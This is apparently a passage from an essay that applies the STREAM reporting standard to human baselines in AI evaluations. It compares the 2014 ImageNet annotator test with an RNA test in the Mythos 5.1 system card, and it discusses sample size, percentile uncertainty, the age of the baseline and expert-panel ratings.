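STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, contains questions about the people tested, the statistics, any differences between the conditions for people and models, and elicitation. They are meant for dangerous-capability evaluations but also work well for the human test on ImageNet. The table applies them to that test and to the RNA test in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

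| Question | ImageNet, 2014 | RNA test, Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Two "expert annotators", one of whom had built the test page | 57 people from "the leading edge" of the US job market in biology and machine learning, tested since 2018 |
| What are the statistics? | Each person's error rate, number of images and an unpaired test | Percentiles and the best score |
| How did conditions differ? | People used a list with 13 pictures per category; the network had learned from 1.2 million images | People had two to three hours; each model had eight attempts with up to two hours of tool use |
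| How did researchers elicit good performance from people? | 500 practice images for A1 and 100 for A2 | A time limit and unspecified incentives |

Russakovsky and colleagues did fairly well by this standard, which appeared eleven years after their work. They mainly left out a paired test and the results of the colleagues who had tried the task at the labelling party.

Better reporting in the original paper would not have prevented the misleading claims of 2015, because He and colleagues already knew that the human figure came from one annotator. Their abstract could have compared their program with "one annotator who had practised on 500 images", which is hardly longer than "human-level performance" and would have made it clear that the claim was about one person.

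### The same questions for Mythos 5.1

The RNA baseline has a much larger sample than the ImageNet one. Anthropic also compares the model's mean score with the human percentiles when it applies its thresholds, so a single lucky attempt cannot put a model above a threshold. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best person at prediction, but Anthropic did not count that as passing the higher threshold.

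Even so, 57 people do not determine the 75th percentile exactly. The standard error of the percentage of people who would score below a given mark is

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 57) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points. The score that Anthropic uses as the 75th percentile could therefore be anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population from which these people came. Describing that population is also difficult. "Leading edge" does not tell a reader what degrees the participants had, how Dyno found them or whether they had worked with RNA before.

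The baseline's age also matters, because Dyno has been testing people since 2018 and the software for analysing biological sequences has improved greatly since then. Early participants may have scored lower than equally able people would today. Reusing the baseline keeps comparisons between models consistent, but a claim that a model matches today's leading specialists would need more recent human scores. To help check for this effect, Anthropic could report whether participants' scores have risen over the years.

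STREAM's questions are harder to apply to the evidence that mattered most for CB-2. Anthropic based that decision mainly on the model's weak ideas and poor judgement in red teaming and the crop exercise. The experts there were rating the model, so their ratings do not measure human performance. Readers could have full details of all 57 people in the RNA baseline and still not know how much to trust the expert panel. To judge that, they would need to know the experts' fields, how long each used the model, whether they rated it independently and how far they disagreed. Anthropic did publish the individual ratings, including the chemist's 0.

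In July 2026 the international network of AI institutes, which brings together national bodies that test AI, published guidance calling for statistically robust human baselines. Under this guidance, a test with 57 participants would be preferable to one with two. But the guidance does not cover uplift studies or expert assessment, so it sets no standard for a chemistry trial with three people in the control group or a panel of three chemists who disagree.
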